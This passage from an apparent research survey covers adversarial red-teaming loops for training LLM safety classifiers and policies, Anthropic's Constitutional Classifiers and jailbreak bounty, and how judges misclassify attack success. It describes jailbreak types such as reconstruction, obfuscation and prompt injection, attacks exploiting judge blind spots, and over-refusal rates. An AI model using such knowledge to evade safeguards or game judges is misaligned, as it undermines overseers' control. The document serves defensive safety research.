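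The collected data was useful for training other models. A Llama classifier with a billion parameters, trained on texts chosen because they fooled the smaller DuoGuard, averaged 75.7 in English. This fits Ziegler and colleagues' finding that successive classifiers tend to share weaknesses. In each round, generating the texts takes about 48 hours, compared with 16 to train the generator and 10 to train the classifier.

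### Choosing harder examples

*CHILLGuard* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) adapted DuoGuard's loop for Chinese and changed how the generator learns from its attempts. The generator writes four versions of each seed and scores their quality from 1 to 5. A version's difficulty depends on whether it fooled the classifier and whether it scored at least 3. The best training pair combines a good text that fooled the classifier with a good text that did not, because the two differ mainly in whether they fooled it. If no such pair exists, the developer can replace one text with a poor one. The developer never trains on a pair of poor texts, since a preference between them would be mostly noise.

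They also adjusted the strength of the KL penalty during training. Let *R* be the quantity inside σ in the generator's loss, which grows as the generator learns to favour the text that fooled the classifier. For each batch, the method sets

$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \beta \cdot \frac{\sigma(\bar{R}_{\text{batch}})}{\sigma(\bar{R})}$$

where the numerator uses the batch's average, after removing outliers, and the denominator uses a running average over earlier batches. If the running average is 0.5 and a new batch averages 0, the penalty's weight falls by about a fifth, which lets the generator change more on pairs it finds hard. If the batch averages 1, the weight rises by about 17%. Yu and colleagues describe this as adapting to individual samples, but every pair in a batch gets the same β.

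They tested each addition on classifiers of three sizes. The figures are F1 scores on their own Chinese test set. The second column adds text from a generator that has not yet trained against the classifier, and the third adds text from one that has.

| Classifier size | Seed data only | Untrained generator | Trained generator | Adjusted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 63.8 | 77.4 | 72.6 | 82.7 |
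| 4B | 79.9 | 85.5 | 88.5 | 89.4 |
| 8B | 78.9 | 84.4 | 88.9 | 89.8 |

In every row, the largest gain comes from the untrained generator, which has had no feedback on what the classifier misses. Training the generator against the classifier adds another three to four points for the larger classifiers but makes the smallest one worse. The adjusted penalty more than reverses that loss but adds only about a point for the others. So most of the benefit seems to come from more varied text. The test set comes from the same pipeline as the training data, which probably inflates all the scores.

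Unlike DuoGuard, CHILLGuard adds all the rewritten texts to the training data, whether or not they fooled the classifier, and leaves those from the previous round out of the final training set. The difficulty grades affect only the generator.

Qi and colleagues make the attacker work harder on each example. For every harmful or harmless prompt in a batch, their attacker tries disguises until one causes a wrong verdict or it reaches a fixed limit, in which case the last attempt goes into training. The guard then trains on the original prompt *x* and the disguised version *x̃* with equal weight:

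$$L = \text{CE}\big(G(\tilde{x}),\, y\big) + \text{CE}\big(G(x),\, y\big)$$

CE is cross-entropy, *G* is the guard's output, and *y* is the label, which the disguise should not change. The second term protects performance on plain prompts. Each round starts from the previous guard's weights. The attacker's weights stay fixed, and it improves by adding to a pool of written strategies and learning which to try next.

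DARWIN's guard started as Qwen3Guard, which had an average recall of 84.7% on nine sets of harmful prompts. Training raised this to 95.0%, compared with 89.0% for the best competitor, YuFeng-XGuard. The trained guard also allowed more of the harmless prompts in both over-refusal tests, although it still blocked one in five on JBB-Benign. The training data may partly explain this improvement, because its harmless half came from OR-Bench, which was built to test over-refusal.

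The more useful comparison holds the training budget and the number of samples constant. A guard trained on a fixed set of attacks from the finished attacker reached 89.6% recall. When the finished attacker wrote new attacks against the guard during training, recall was 92.5%. An attacker that kept adding strategies but ignored feedback from the current guard gave 91.7%, and the full system gave 95.0%. Targeting the guard's current weaknesses therefore seems to add about three points of recall, a cleaner result than either DuoGuard or CHILLGuard offers.

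Qi and colleagues also kept some families of attack out of training. Attacks from those families succeeded 54% of the time against an early guard and 26% against the final one. The training helped against unfamiliar attacks, but a guard that still misses about a quarter of them will need more than this kind of training before it can protect a model against serious misuse.

### Written rules and generated data

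Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built its Constitutional Classifiers to stop people from extracting information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The main concern was a universal jailbreak, which works on nearly every harmful question in a field. Sharma and colleagues had tried training the policy model to resist attacks that had succeeded, but in preliminary experiments the resistance did not carry over reliably, for instance from ordinary text to code.

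The "constitution" is a plain-language rulebook that lists harmful and harmless categories. For chemical weapons, the harmful categories include purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless ones include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medicines. The harmless list is essential for limiting over-refusal, because without it the classifier would be trained on few examples of harmless chemistry.

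A helpful-only model, trained to be helpful but not to refuse, writes questions in every category and then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes accidental refusals. The pipeline multiplies the remaining examples by translating them, rewording them and applying known jailbreak techniques. It does this to both harmful and harmless examples, which protects against the shortcut that *DARWIN* measured. Contractors provide more harmless text, since Anthropic does not use its customers' conversations for this purpose.

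To add harder attacks through the automated red-teaming pipeline, developers give a helpful-only model forbidden questions from the generated data and descriptions of known techniques. The model then writes new attacks, including long ones that unfold over several turns. Some attacks get an answer by turning the forbidden question into a harmless one. Labeling these "harmful" and training on them could make the classifiers over-refuse. Judging by its name, the pipeline's helpful-only overlap grading step compares the answer obtained by an attack with a helpful-only model's answer, which would help catch such cases.

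The system uses one classifier for the user's input and another for the policy's output. The output classifier has to judge a reply while the policy is still writing it, because users expect to see text as it appears. After each token, it estimates the probability *p_t* that the complete reply will be harmful, and training minimises

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{text}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{CE}(p_t, y)$$

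where *y* is the label of the complete reply and *L*_text is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which acts as a restraint. Early in training, *p_t* is the classifier's score at that token alone. It gradually becomes the highest score so far, because in use a single high score stops the reply and nothing can take that back.

### Thousands of hours of human attacks

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. A language model graded each answer by comparing it with one from a model without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so their headline figure of over 3,000 hours is conservative.

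None of the 113 reports showed the model answering all ten questions in even half the detail of an unguarded model. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six questions across all their reports. One report at first appeared to show a universal jailbreak because a software error let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged a reply. Many of the best results came from weaknesses in the judging. Participants reworded questions until they were nearly harmless, or got the model to write very long answers that happened to match many of the judge's criteria.

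This robustness came with too many refusals for anyone to deploy the prototype. It refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version with a longer list of harmless categories, more varied training data and new thresholds. They tested it on chemical weapons with automatically generated jailbreaks, including kinds not seen in training. The share of jailbreaks that succeeded fell from 86% to under 5%. On 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Refusals rose more noticeably on harmless chemistry questions.

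These results are good, but they come from a different system than the one people had spent thousands of hours attacking. The 2025 paper therefore does not show that a single classifier could withstand skilled human attackers without disrupting ordinary use.

### Changing what the classifier can see

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues took up that problem in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026. Further testing had found two kinds of attack that got past the earlier design. Reconstruction attacks hide a harmful request in pieces within a longer text, while obfuscation attacks make the policy model disguise its reply. Both tend to make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another, though a better attack might reduce the loss.

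Retraining cannot fix some of these misses. A disguised reply may be harmful after one prompt and harmless after another, but a classifier that reads only the reply must give it the same score both times. Training on more examples would only raise or lower that score for both prompts. The 2026 system instead uses an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and reply together. The researchers reused their input classifier for this without special training.

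The exchange classifier halved the rate at which human attackers found serious vulnerabilities, but it used 50% more compute than the earlier pair. A two-stage cascade reduced this. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which makes the decision. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because each one only leads to a second check. It is about a third of the size of the larger one and passes on roughly 10% of traffic. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses about 0.33 + 0.1 = 0.43. Together with newer models and more efficient software, the cascade reduced the exchange classifier's compute by a factor of 5.4.

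That calculation also shows where the remaining money goes, since the small classifier accounts for about three quarters of the total. The final system replaces it with an activation probe. As the policy writes, its network already computes activations for every token, and the probe takes a weighted sum of them:

$$p_t = \sigma(w^\top a_t + b)$$

The vector *a_t* contains the activations from all layers at token *t*, and training adjusts only the weights *w* and the constant *b*. Applying them to the activations of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would take about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

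Training the probe presents a problem because the labels apply to whole exchanges. Imagine two replies with the same innocent opening, of which only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the score for the opening towards 0.5. The researchers first average the raw score, before σ is applied, over 16 tokens so that one odd token cannot stop a reply. They then weight each position's loss by

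$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau}}$$

where *z̄_t* is the averaged score and τ was set to 1. A position scored at 3 gets about 400 times the weight of one scored at −3. The probe can therefore give the innocent opening a low score without being penalised for what comes later, while a confident false alarm in a harmless reply adds heavily to the loss.

In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the verdict weights their two scores nearly equally. The combination works better than either alone, probably because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. Two text classifiers agreed with each other more than either agreed with the probe, and combining those two helped less.

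The table compares the successive systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Cost is relative to the earlier design.

| System | Cost | Serious vulnerabilities | Human attack attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
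| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a universal jailbreak. Its rate of 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts is the lowest of the four, but it is based on a single vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts. At the earlier design's rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a one-in-nine chance of producing one or none. The reduction in cost is clear. The evidence for better robustness is weaker, although all three newer systems had lower vulnerability rates than the earlier design.

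The bounty programme may also miss what stronger attackers can do. Experts outside the programme used automated tools and considerable effort to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade.

The refusal figures in the two papers are not comparable, although the newer paper calls both of them refusal rates. The 0.38% from 2025 is the increase in refusals when Anthropic added classifiers to a model that already refused some requests. It comes from a sample of conversations and a rulebook limited to chemical weapons. The 0.05% from 2026 is the share of all queries that the final system flagged during a month of production traffic. The more than sevenfold difference between the two is therefore not a reliable measure of improvement. The table offers a fairer comparison, a drop from 0.073% to 0.050%, or about a third. Some of the flagged queries were presumably harmful, so the final system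 probably wrongly blocked less than 0.05% of traffic.

### Adding newly reported jailbreaks

After deployment, the people looking for new attacks are mostly outside the company. Sharma and colleagues recommend supplementing their classifiers with rapid response, which Peng and colleagues proposed in 2024 to block a new jailbreak after seeing only a few examples.

Retraining is easier when the training set is generated, because a report of a missed attack does not have to supply the data. The developer can add a description of the new technique to the red-teaming pipeline, and the helpful-only model will apply it to many forbidden questions. If the technique is a way of transforming text, the developer can also apply it to the existing examples, including the harmless ones. The developer then filters the new examples, retrains the classifier and sets its threshold again, as with any other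 new data. When a report reveals a whole subject that the classifier should cover, the developer adds a category to the rulebook and generates data for it. Sharma and colleagues say they fixed weaknesses this way during development without collecting new data by hand.

Qi and colleagues automate the search for reports with a program that gathers attack strategies from public platforms. It discards those that closely resemble ones already in its pool and tests the rest on a safety-trained model in an isolated environment. It adds a strategy to the pool if it succeeds often enough. Without the strategies from public platforms, the attacker's success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.2% to 52.0%, so people were still contributing ideas that the program did not find by itself.

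A reported jailbreak can also serve as a test if the developer keeps it out of training. When Cunningham and colleagues evaluated their probes on about 7,000 human attacks, they used only attacks by people who had contributed nothing to the training data. Splitting the data by person is stricter than splitting it by attack, since one person's attempts are often variations on the same idea. But such a test covers only attackers who share their work, and someone who wants to use a jailbreak has good reason to keep it private.

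## Judging which attacks succeeded

The judge's verdict is the loop's only evidence that an attack worked. The attacker's reward and the labels or rewards that train the defender all depend on it. If the judge marks a real success as a failure, the attacker learns to avoid that kind of attack and the defender gets no training against it. If the judge marks a failure as a success, both models train on a mistake. More rounds won't fix either error, because every round relies on the same judge.

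### When most reported successes are false

In a hypothetical example, an attacker makes 10,000 attempts and 100 succeed. The judge correctly reports 90 of these successes, but it also reports 2% of the 9,900 failed attempts, or 198, as successes. Its precision, the share of reported successes that are real, is therefore 90 out of 288, or about 31%. Its accuracy, the share of all attempts it judges correctly, still looks excellent at about 97.9%, but a judge that never reported a success would have an accuracy of 99%.

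The judge's precision depends on how often attacks succeed. If 1,000 of the attempts had succeeded, the same judge would have reported 900 real successes and 180 false ones, a precision of 83%. With ten real successes, precision would be about 4%, so the training data gets worse as the defender improves and fewer attacks succeed.

If the developer adds all 288 reported successes to a classifier's training data as harmful examples, 198 of them will be harmless texts that the judge wrongly labelled harmful. Training on these pushes the classifier towards blocking similar requests. The judge also missed ten successful attacks, which are lost if the developer discards the reported failures. If the developer instead uses the reported failures as harmless examples, including these ten attacks trains the classifier to let working attacks through.

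The effect on the attacker depends on where the false successes fall. If a kind of attack truly succeeds at rate *s*, the judge reports successes at the rate

$$\hat{s} = f + (r - f)\,s$$

where *r* is the judge's recall, here 0.9, and *f* is its false-positive rate, here 0.02. If both are the same for every kind of attack, better attacks still earn more reward, and the false successes mostly add noise. But suppose all 198 came from 400 attempts in one odd style that never really works. That style would earn a reward about half the time, compared with less than 1% for everything else. The attacker would move towards it, and reported success would climb towards 50% while real success fell towards zero.

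A judge's error rates can also differ between targets. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the judge therefore overstates attack success against one system, at 60%, and understates it against another, at 46%.

### Classifiers, language models, programs and people

A fixed safety classifier judges attacks quickly and takes little compute. For one of its tasks, *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* judged success by the highest score OpenAI's Moderation API gave in any harm category, with a threshold of 0.5. A general classifier like this flags harmful content of any kind, so it may count a harmful reply as a success even if the reply is unrelated to the attacker's request.

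A prompted language model can apply written criteria to a particular request. For harmful advice, Wallace and colleagues score how close the reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. A prompted judge is more flexible but takes more compute per verdict. Owiredu-Ashley also points out that a safety-trained judge may refuse to assess harmful text or score it too low.

Some outcomes need no interpretation. Wallace and colleagues also train on prompt injections, which plant instructions in material the model reads. In some of these tasks, the defender has to keep a PIN secret, and a program can check whether it did. People can judge the cases that a program cannot, but they are slow and make mistakes too.

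Measuring any judge's accuracy requires criteria for success, and Chouldechova and colleagues find that red-teaming studies seldom set these out. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) counted a clear attempt at the harmful behaviour as a success even if the resulting code had errors. That is a sensible test of whether safety training withstood the attack, but a weaker measure of how much harm the reply could do.

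### How HarmBench trained its judge

Mazeika and colleagues wanted a judge that other researchers could download and that would not change without warning, as a commercial model might. They prompted GPT-4 to apply their criteria, then trained a smaller model, Llama 2 13B, to reproduce its verdicts.

In each round, the researchers collected 10,000 to 15,000 replies from a pool of 10 to 20 chat models and had both GPT-4 and the current judge label them. To focus on hard examples, they added the replies on which the two disagreed to the training data. They then retrained the judge from the original Llama 2 model on all the training data collected so far. Over 15 rounds, the judge's agreement with GPT-4 and its accuracy on human labels both rose steadily. This is much like retraining a safety classifier on its misses, but GPT-4 supplied the labels, so the judge could also learn GPT-4's mistakes.

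The finished judge agreed with people on 93.2% of about 600 replies, compared with 66.9% for Llama Guard and 88.4% for GPT-4 with an earlier paper's prompt. The 93.2% is probably slightly too high, because the researchers had tuned their GPT-4 prompts on the same replies.

They also tested the judge on three kinds of reply that are hard to classify. It correctly classified 96% of replies that began with a refusal and then complied, 98% of harmless paragraphs and 93% of harmful replies to some other request. Llama Guard's accuracy was 51%, 99% and 73%. A judge that fails the first test would count an attack as unsuccessful whenever the reply opened with a refusal, even if the policy then complied.

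### Judges on unfamiliar replies

A judge that does well on standard replies may not do as well on the replies that attacks produce. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, had a language model rewrite 100 replies, half of them harmful, in different styles. A person who relabelled the new versions agreed almost perfectly with the original labels. The researchers also altered the original replies to mislead the judge, leaving the harmful content in place. The table shows the share of harmful replies that each judge missed.

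| Judge | Original replies | Rewritten as stories | Altered to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 100% |

Each figure is based on only 50 harmful replies, so small differences mean little. But WildGuard went from the lowest miss rate to missing every harmful reply, so a low miss rate on ordinary replies is not a sound basis for choosing a judge. A stronger version of another alteration raised the miss rate of HarmBench's classifier to 94%. An attacker trained against such a judge would get no reward for successful attacks when the replies took a form the judge misses.

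*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined the opposite mistake. The researchers ran five attacks on four open models and used the StrongREJECT judge to pick out harmful replies. People then labelled 6,642 of its picks. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 were harmful, so nearly four in five reported successes were false. The text swaps the two percentages, but it also reports fewer replies at higher harm ratings, which fits the lower count.

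Four other judges did little better than guessing on a balanced subset of these replies. The paper's title overstates the problem somewhat, because StrongREJECT had already removed the plain refusals that almost any judge classifies correctly. Still, a loop trains on reported successes, and among these the judges hardly distinguished real ones from false ones.

False successes also accumulate when an attacker gets many tries. With a 2% false-positive rate and independent errors, 100 failed attempts at the same request have an 87% chance of producing at least one reported success. Best-of-N, an attack that can make up to 10,000 attempts per request, looked strongest in one of the paper's comparisons but became the weakest when the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's precision.

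### Attacks that satisfy only the judge

An attacker rewarded by a judge may learn to exploit the judge's errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared an attack that ignores judges with a version that uses a judge's feedback. A different judge, JailJudge, scored replies from one target. It scored a harmful reply above a harmless one 64% of the time for the attack without feedback and 48% for the version with it, where guessing would give 50%. This result covers only one judge and one target, but it is what we would expect if feedback leads the attack towards replies that judges score incorrectly.

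A judge that grades the reply correctly can still reward a useless attack. If the attacker's prompt already contains the forbidden material and asks only for a translation, the reply will be harmful but give the attacker no new information. Wallace and colleagues reject these attacks, along with any that do not resemble a plausible conversation. For prompt injections, they give zero reward when the attacker changes something a real attacker could not reach. They checked these filters by reading examples and report no error rate.

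Label drift, in which a rewritten prompt changes meaning but keeps its seed's label, can cause training errors in a policy as well as a classifier. If a harmful seed becomes a harmless prompt, a helpful answer can be mistaken for a successful attack, and the policy learns to refuse that prompt. If a harmless seed becomes a harmful prompt, the policy learns to answer it.

Liu and colleagues counter drift by rewarding the attacker for keeping the seed's original intent, as described earlier. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) uses a gate instead:

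$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{sim}(a, q) > \tau]\cdot J(q, y)$$

Here *q* is the original request, *a* is the attack and *y* is the target's reply. The judge's score *J* is 0 for safe, ½ for controversial and 1 for unsafe. The attacker gets no reward unless the similarity between the attack and the request exceeds the threshold τ. Earlier methods compared the request with the reply, so they had to query the target before discarding a bad attack. The new gate avoids those queries, but similarity is only a rough guide to intent. A question about preventing a crime may sound much like one about committing it, and the gate may reject a well-disguised attack because it looks too different from the request.

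### Blind spots that judges and defenders share

Safety classifiers often learn from similar data, so attacks that fool a defender may also fool its judge. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) measured this overlap. Jev, a commercial judge that returns a probability of harm, confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful replies in a test set as safe. Llama Guard 3 confidently missed 10.9% of the harmful replies, so it would have missed about 3 of those 30 if its errors were independent of Jev's. It missed 15 of them, and WildGuard missed 16.

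If Jev were the defender and Llama Guard 3 the judge, the judge would miss 11% of harmful replies in general but 50% of those that got past the defender. The loop would never correct those misses, and its reported attack success would fall as training removed the errors that the judge detected. When the classifier's verdict is the policy's reward, the policy can exploit the same kind of misses.

Stronger models had nearly the same blind spot. Lee and colleagues had people label 200 replies from policies trained on Jev's scores. Jev had confidently passed 10 of the replies that the final labels marked as harmful. GPT-4o-mini caught none of the ten, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught one. But none of the ten had been called harmful by both annotators, and the annotators' agreement over the whole sample was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.21 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).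 Some of these apparent misses may therefore be borderline cases with no clear answer.

HarmBench includes a second judge for use during attack development, so that attackers don't train on the judge that will score them. This second judge has a different base model and was trained on half of the same data. The two judges made 51 and 41 errors on the human-labelled replies. They had 26 errors in common, whereas independent errors would overlap on only three or four replies, so an attack that fools the development judge has a good chance of fooling the official one. Mazeika and colleagues nevertheless considered the two judges distinct enough.

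### The cost of better verdicts

Adding a second judge helps only if its errors differ from the first judge's. In the invented example, suppose a success counts only when two equally good judges both report it. If their errors were independent, they would confirm 81 real successes and about 4 false ones, for a precision of 95%. If half of the first judge's false successes also fooled the second, they would confirm 99 false ones, and precision would be 45%. Requiring both judges to agree would also double the number of verdicts the developer pays for and lose nine real successes.

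Owiredu-Ashley's ADVERSA used three judges, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, which were also the targets. Each scored replies from 1 for a flat refusal to 5 for full compliance, without seeing the other scores. An attack counted as a success if the median score was at least 4. Across 15 conversations and about 336 judge calls, there were four successes, and the judges were unanimous on all of them. They disagreed mostly over whether a refusal was a 1 or a 2, which doesn't affect whether an attack counts as a success.

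This is encouraging, but there were only four successes, and the sample was too small to show whether the models judged their own replies more leniently. Nobody labelled the replies by hand, so the study measured agreement between judges, not accuracy. Owiredu-Ashley says the median prevented errors by individual judges, but without human labels we can't know whether the outvoted judge was wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges could be nearly unanimous about a type of request and still mostly wrong.

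Human audits can measure accuracy, but wrongly reported successes take much less work to find than missed ones. In the invented example, a person could check all 288 reported successes in a day or two. The ten missed successes are spread among 9,712 reported failures, so the auditor would have to read about 970 failures to find each one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled only reported successes for this reason, so it cannot show how many real successes StrongREJECT missed.

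The human labels used to audit a judge can also be wrong. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) had reviewers recheck 84 replies on which its judge and the first human label disagreed, without telling them either verdict. The reviewers overturned the human label in 18 cases, including 16 of the 74 that had been counted as misses by the judge. This check can only raise the judge's measured accuracy, because nobody rechecked the replies on which the judge and the first labeller agreed, where both could have been wrong.

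Sending only uncertain verdicts to a stronger judge reduces the number of calls to that judge. With Jev as the first judge, 19.4% of replies were sent on, but 11.2% of harmful replies never reached the second judge because Jev passed them with high confidence. Raising the confidence threshold cut those misses to 1.9% but sent on 63% of all replies, which removes most of the saving.

The developer can sometimes choose tasks whose outcomes a program can check. HarmBench does this for copyright by comparing overlapping chunks of a reply with stored fingerprints of the protected text, allowing for small differences. For agents, the program can check whether a forbidden action happened. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) shows why such a check is better than asking a judge to interpret a record of the agent's actions. In audits with equal numbers of reported successes and failures, its two judges agreed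 with people 94% and 98% of the time. Every error was a reported success in which the required effect had not happened, so about 12% and 4% of the reported successes in the audits were false.

Tasks with outcomes that a program can check take work to build, and they cover only harms that someone can specify in advance. The program can detect that an agent deleted a file or revealed a password, but not that a paragraph of medical advice is dangerous.

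## Training the policy to withstand the attacker

A classifier only has to give the right verdict, but a policy also has to answer the user or finish a task. Because a policy can become harder to attack simply by doing less, developers who train it as the defender have to reward useful work as well as resistance. They disagree about how to do this and about whether the attacker should share the policy's weights.

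Co-training is supposed to avoid the narrow resistance that Anthropic got from training its policy on past attacks, because the attacker keeps adapting as the policy changes.

### One model in both roles

In Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and defender, and each role first writes its reasoning in a section that the other role never sees. A judge, the safety classifier WildGuard, labels whether the attack is harmful and whether the reply is harmful or a refusal, treating these as three separate labels. The main rewards, described in the first section, follow from these labels and are zero-sum, so the attacker loses whatever the defender gains. Both roles also get a small reward for keeping their reasoning separate from their answer.

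Opposite rewards for the same weights create a practical problem. Suppose most attacks succeed early in training, so the attacker's rewards average 1 and the defender's average −1. If training compared every output with the joint average of 0, an attack that earned 0 would count as average even though most attacks did better. A reply that earned 0 would also count as average, even though most replies did worse. Liu and colleagues instead compare attacks only with attacks and replies only with replies:

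$$A^{\text{norm}} = \frac{A - \text{mean}(A_{\text{role}})}{\text{std}(A_{\text{role}})}$$

*A* is the reward after the KL penalty, and the mean and standard deviation are computed separately for each role. Liu and colleagues found this step critical for training a single model in both roles.

They trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 26,000 seed prompts, half of them harmless. They tested the models on 14 benchmarks, made up of 11 fixed sets of prompts and three automated attacks that adapt to their target. The paper's headline safety improvement of up to 95% matches Llama 3.1 8B's result on plain harmful requests, where the failure rate dropped from 6.3% to 0.3%. On disguised requests, which are the reason for having an attacker, the four models that already had safety training failed 33% to 68% less often than before.

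The ablations give a better idea of what self-play contributes, and the table shows their results for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. WildJailbreak is a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them disguised. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to ordinary prompts over GPT-4o's. "Ordinary examples" are 30,000 prompts, with answers from the original model, that the developers mixed into training to preserve conversational quality.

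| Training | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | HarmBench attacks that succeeded | Harmless disguised prompts answered | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 13.1% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4% | 8.3% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.6% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Fixed attacks, ordinary examples | 50.5% | 8.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, ordinary examples | 37.2% | 6.4% | 96.9% | 38.1% |
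| Self-play, no hidden reasoning | 30.8% | 3.1% | 94.8% | 37.7% |

On WildJailbreak, self-play clearly beats training on fixed attacks, but it leads to about two to three more refusals per hundred harmless prompts. The model trained on fixed attacks quickly became almost perfect at handling them, while the self-play defender struggled at first because its opponent was improving too. The training curves would therefore have led a developer to expect the opposite result. But on DAN, a set of hand-written jailbreaks, the two models trained with ordinary examples were practically level, at 10.4% for fixed attacks and 10.6% for self-play.

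The ordinary examples restored the model's conversational quality but reduced some of its resistance. In the last row, removing the hidden reasoning preserved quality without any ordinary examples, which suggests that the reasoning caused much of the loss in quality for this model. But the same change made Llama 3.1 8B answer only 52.8% of harmless disguised prompts, compared with 93.6% for the full method. A recipe tuned on one family of models may therefore fail badly on another.

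Self-play also helped keep the attacker's tactics varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen defender, 86% of its attacks used one tactic. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of the attacks.

WildGuard provided the training rewards and also scored some of the tests, so the policy could have learned to satisfy WildGuard in particular. Liu and colleagues checked this by training with Qwen3Guard as the judge and testing with WildGuard, and the gains remained. Other judges scored the automated attacks. This is fairly good evidence that the improvement is real, although different judges can make the same mistakes.

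The automated attacks also showed that the method is weakest against attacks spread over several turns. Training reduced the success rate of PAIR, which repeatedly revises a single prompt, from 21.8% to 10.8% against the 14-billion-parameter model. X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack, still succeeded most of the time after training. Its success rate fell from 88% to 62%, 88% to 80% and 76% to 66% against the Qwen models, in order of size. Self-RedTeam trains on single prompts and replies, so the defender gets no training on conversations that become harmful gradually.

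### The argument for separate weights

Wang, Wang and colleagues, in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, also have the model attack itself. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue against this because sharing weights entangles two opposing objectives and makes the attacks less varied and less difficult. In the worst case, the defender's training teaches the attacker to refuse to write attacks. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, also object that training the two roles pushes the same weights in conflicting directions.

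Self-RedTeam's results count against the strongest form of this argument. Its attacker kept producing varied attacks, and resistance to disguised attacks improved in all five models. Normalising the rewards by role may have prevented the worst conflicts. The results don't rule out the weaker claim that separate models would have done better.

Paulus and colleagues also object that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is not safe to deploy. The 14 benchmarks measure how Self-RedTeam's model defends, so they do not show whether a user could prompt it back into the attacker's role. This matters most for models with public weights, because anyone who downloads one can give it the attacker's instructions.

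Separate weights also let the developer choose a model suited to attacking. Paulus and colleagues found that the safety-trained Llama model refused to write attacks, so they trained it as the defender and used a version with its refusals removed as the attacker.

Their system, AdvGame, changes the rewards as well as the weights. In a strictly zero-sum game, the attacker gains from anything that is bad for the defender, including a gibberish reply. Paulus and colleagues consider this too easy a win, since an attacker that learns to confuse the defender teaches it little about safety. AdvGame therefore rewards the attacker for getting the defender to treat a harmful prompt as harmless, or a harmless one as harmful. The defender should comply when the seed is harmless and deflect when it is harmful, by offering safe information on a related subject. A gibberish reply neither complies nor deflects,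 so it doesn't help either side.

This objection is weaker against Self-RedTeam than it first appears. With both reward amounts set to 1, Self-RedTeam's attacker loses 2 when the defender refuses a harmful prompt and gains 2 when it gives a harmful answer. The judge would presumably label gibberish as harmless and not a refusal, so the two rewards would cancel and the attacker would get 0, which is better than a refusal but worse than a successful attack.

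AdvGame also replaces numerical scores with comparisons. For each seed, the attacker writes two prompts and the defender writes two replies to each. A judge picks the better reply to each prompt, then compares the two prompts using those better replies, so the attacker gets little credit for a success that depended on one bad reply. A prompt that changes the seed's meaning loses to one that preserves it. The defender trains on the reply comparisons and the attacker on the prompt comparisons, both with DPO, the method DuoGuard uses for its generator. Paulus and colleagues prefer comparisons because a judge can often identify the safer of two replies even when its absolute scores are unreliable.

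The prompts and replies come from copies of the two models whose weights are running averages of the models' recent weights, so a sudden change in one model does not immediately change the other's training data.

### What separation seems to contribute

Paulus and colleagues compared AdvGame with Self-RedTeam on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, using GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded. The third column gives results for a version of AdvGame that uses numerical scores instead of comparisons.

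| Benchmark | Original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame, scores | AdvGame, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6% | 16.8% | 14.9% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 22.3% | 8.5% |
| DAN | 36.3% | 36.3% | 31.7% | 10.3% |

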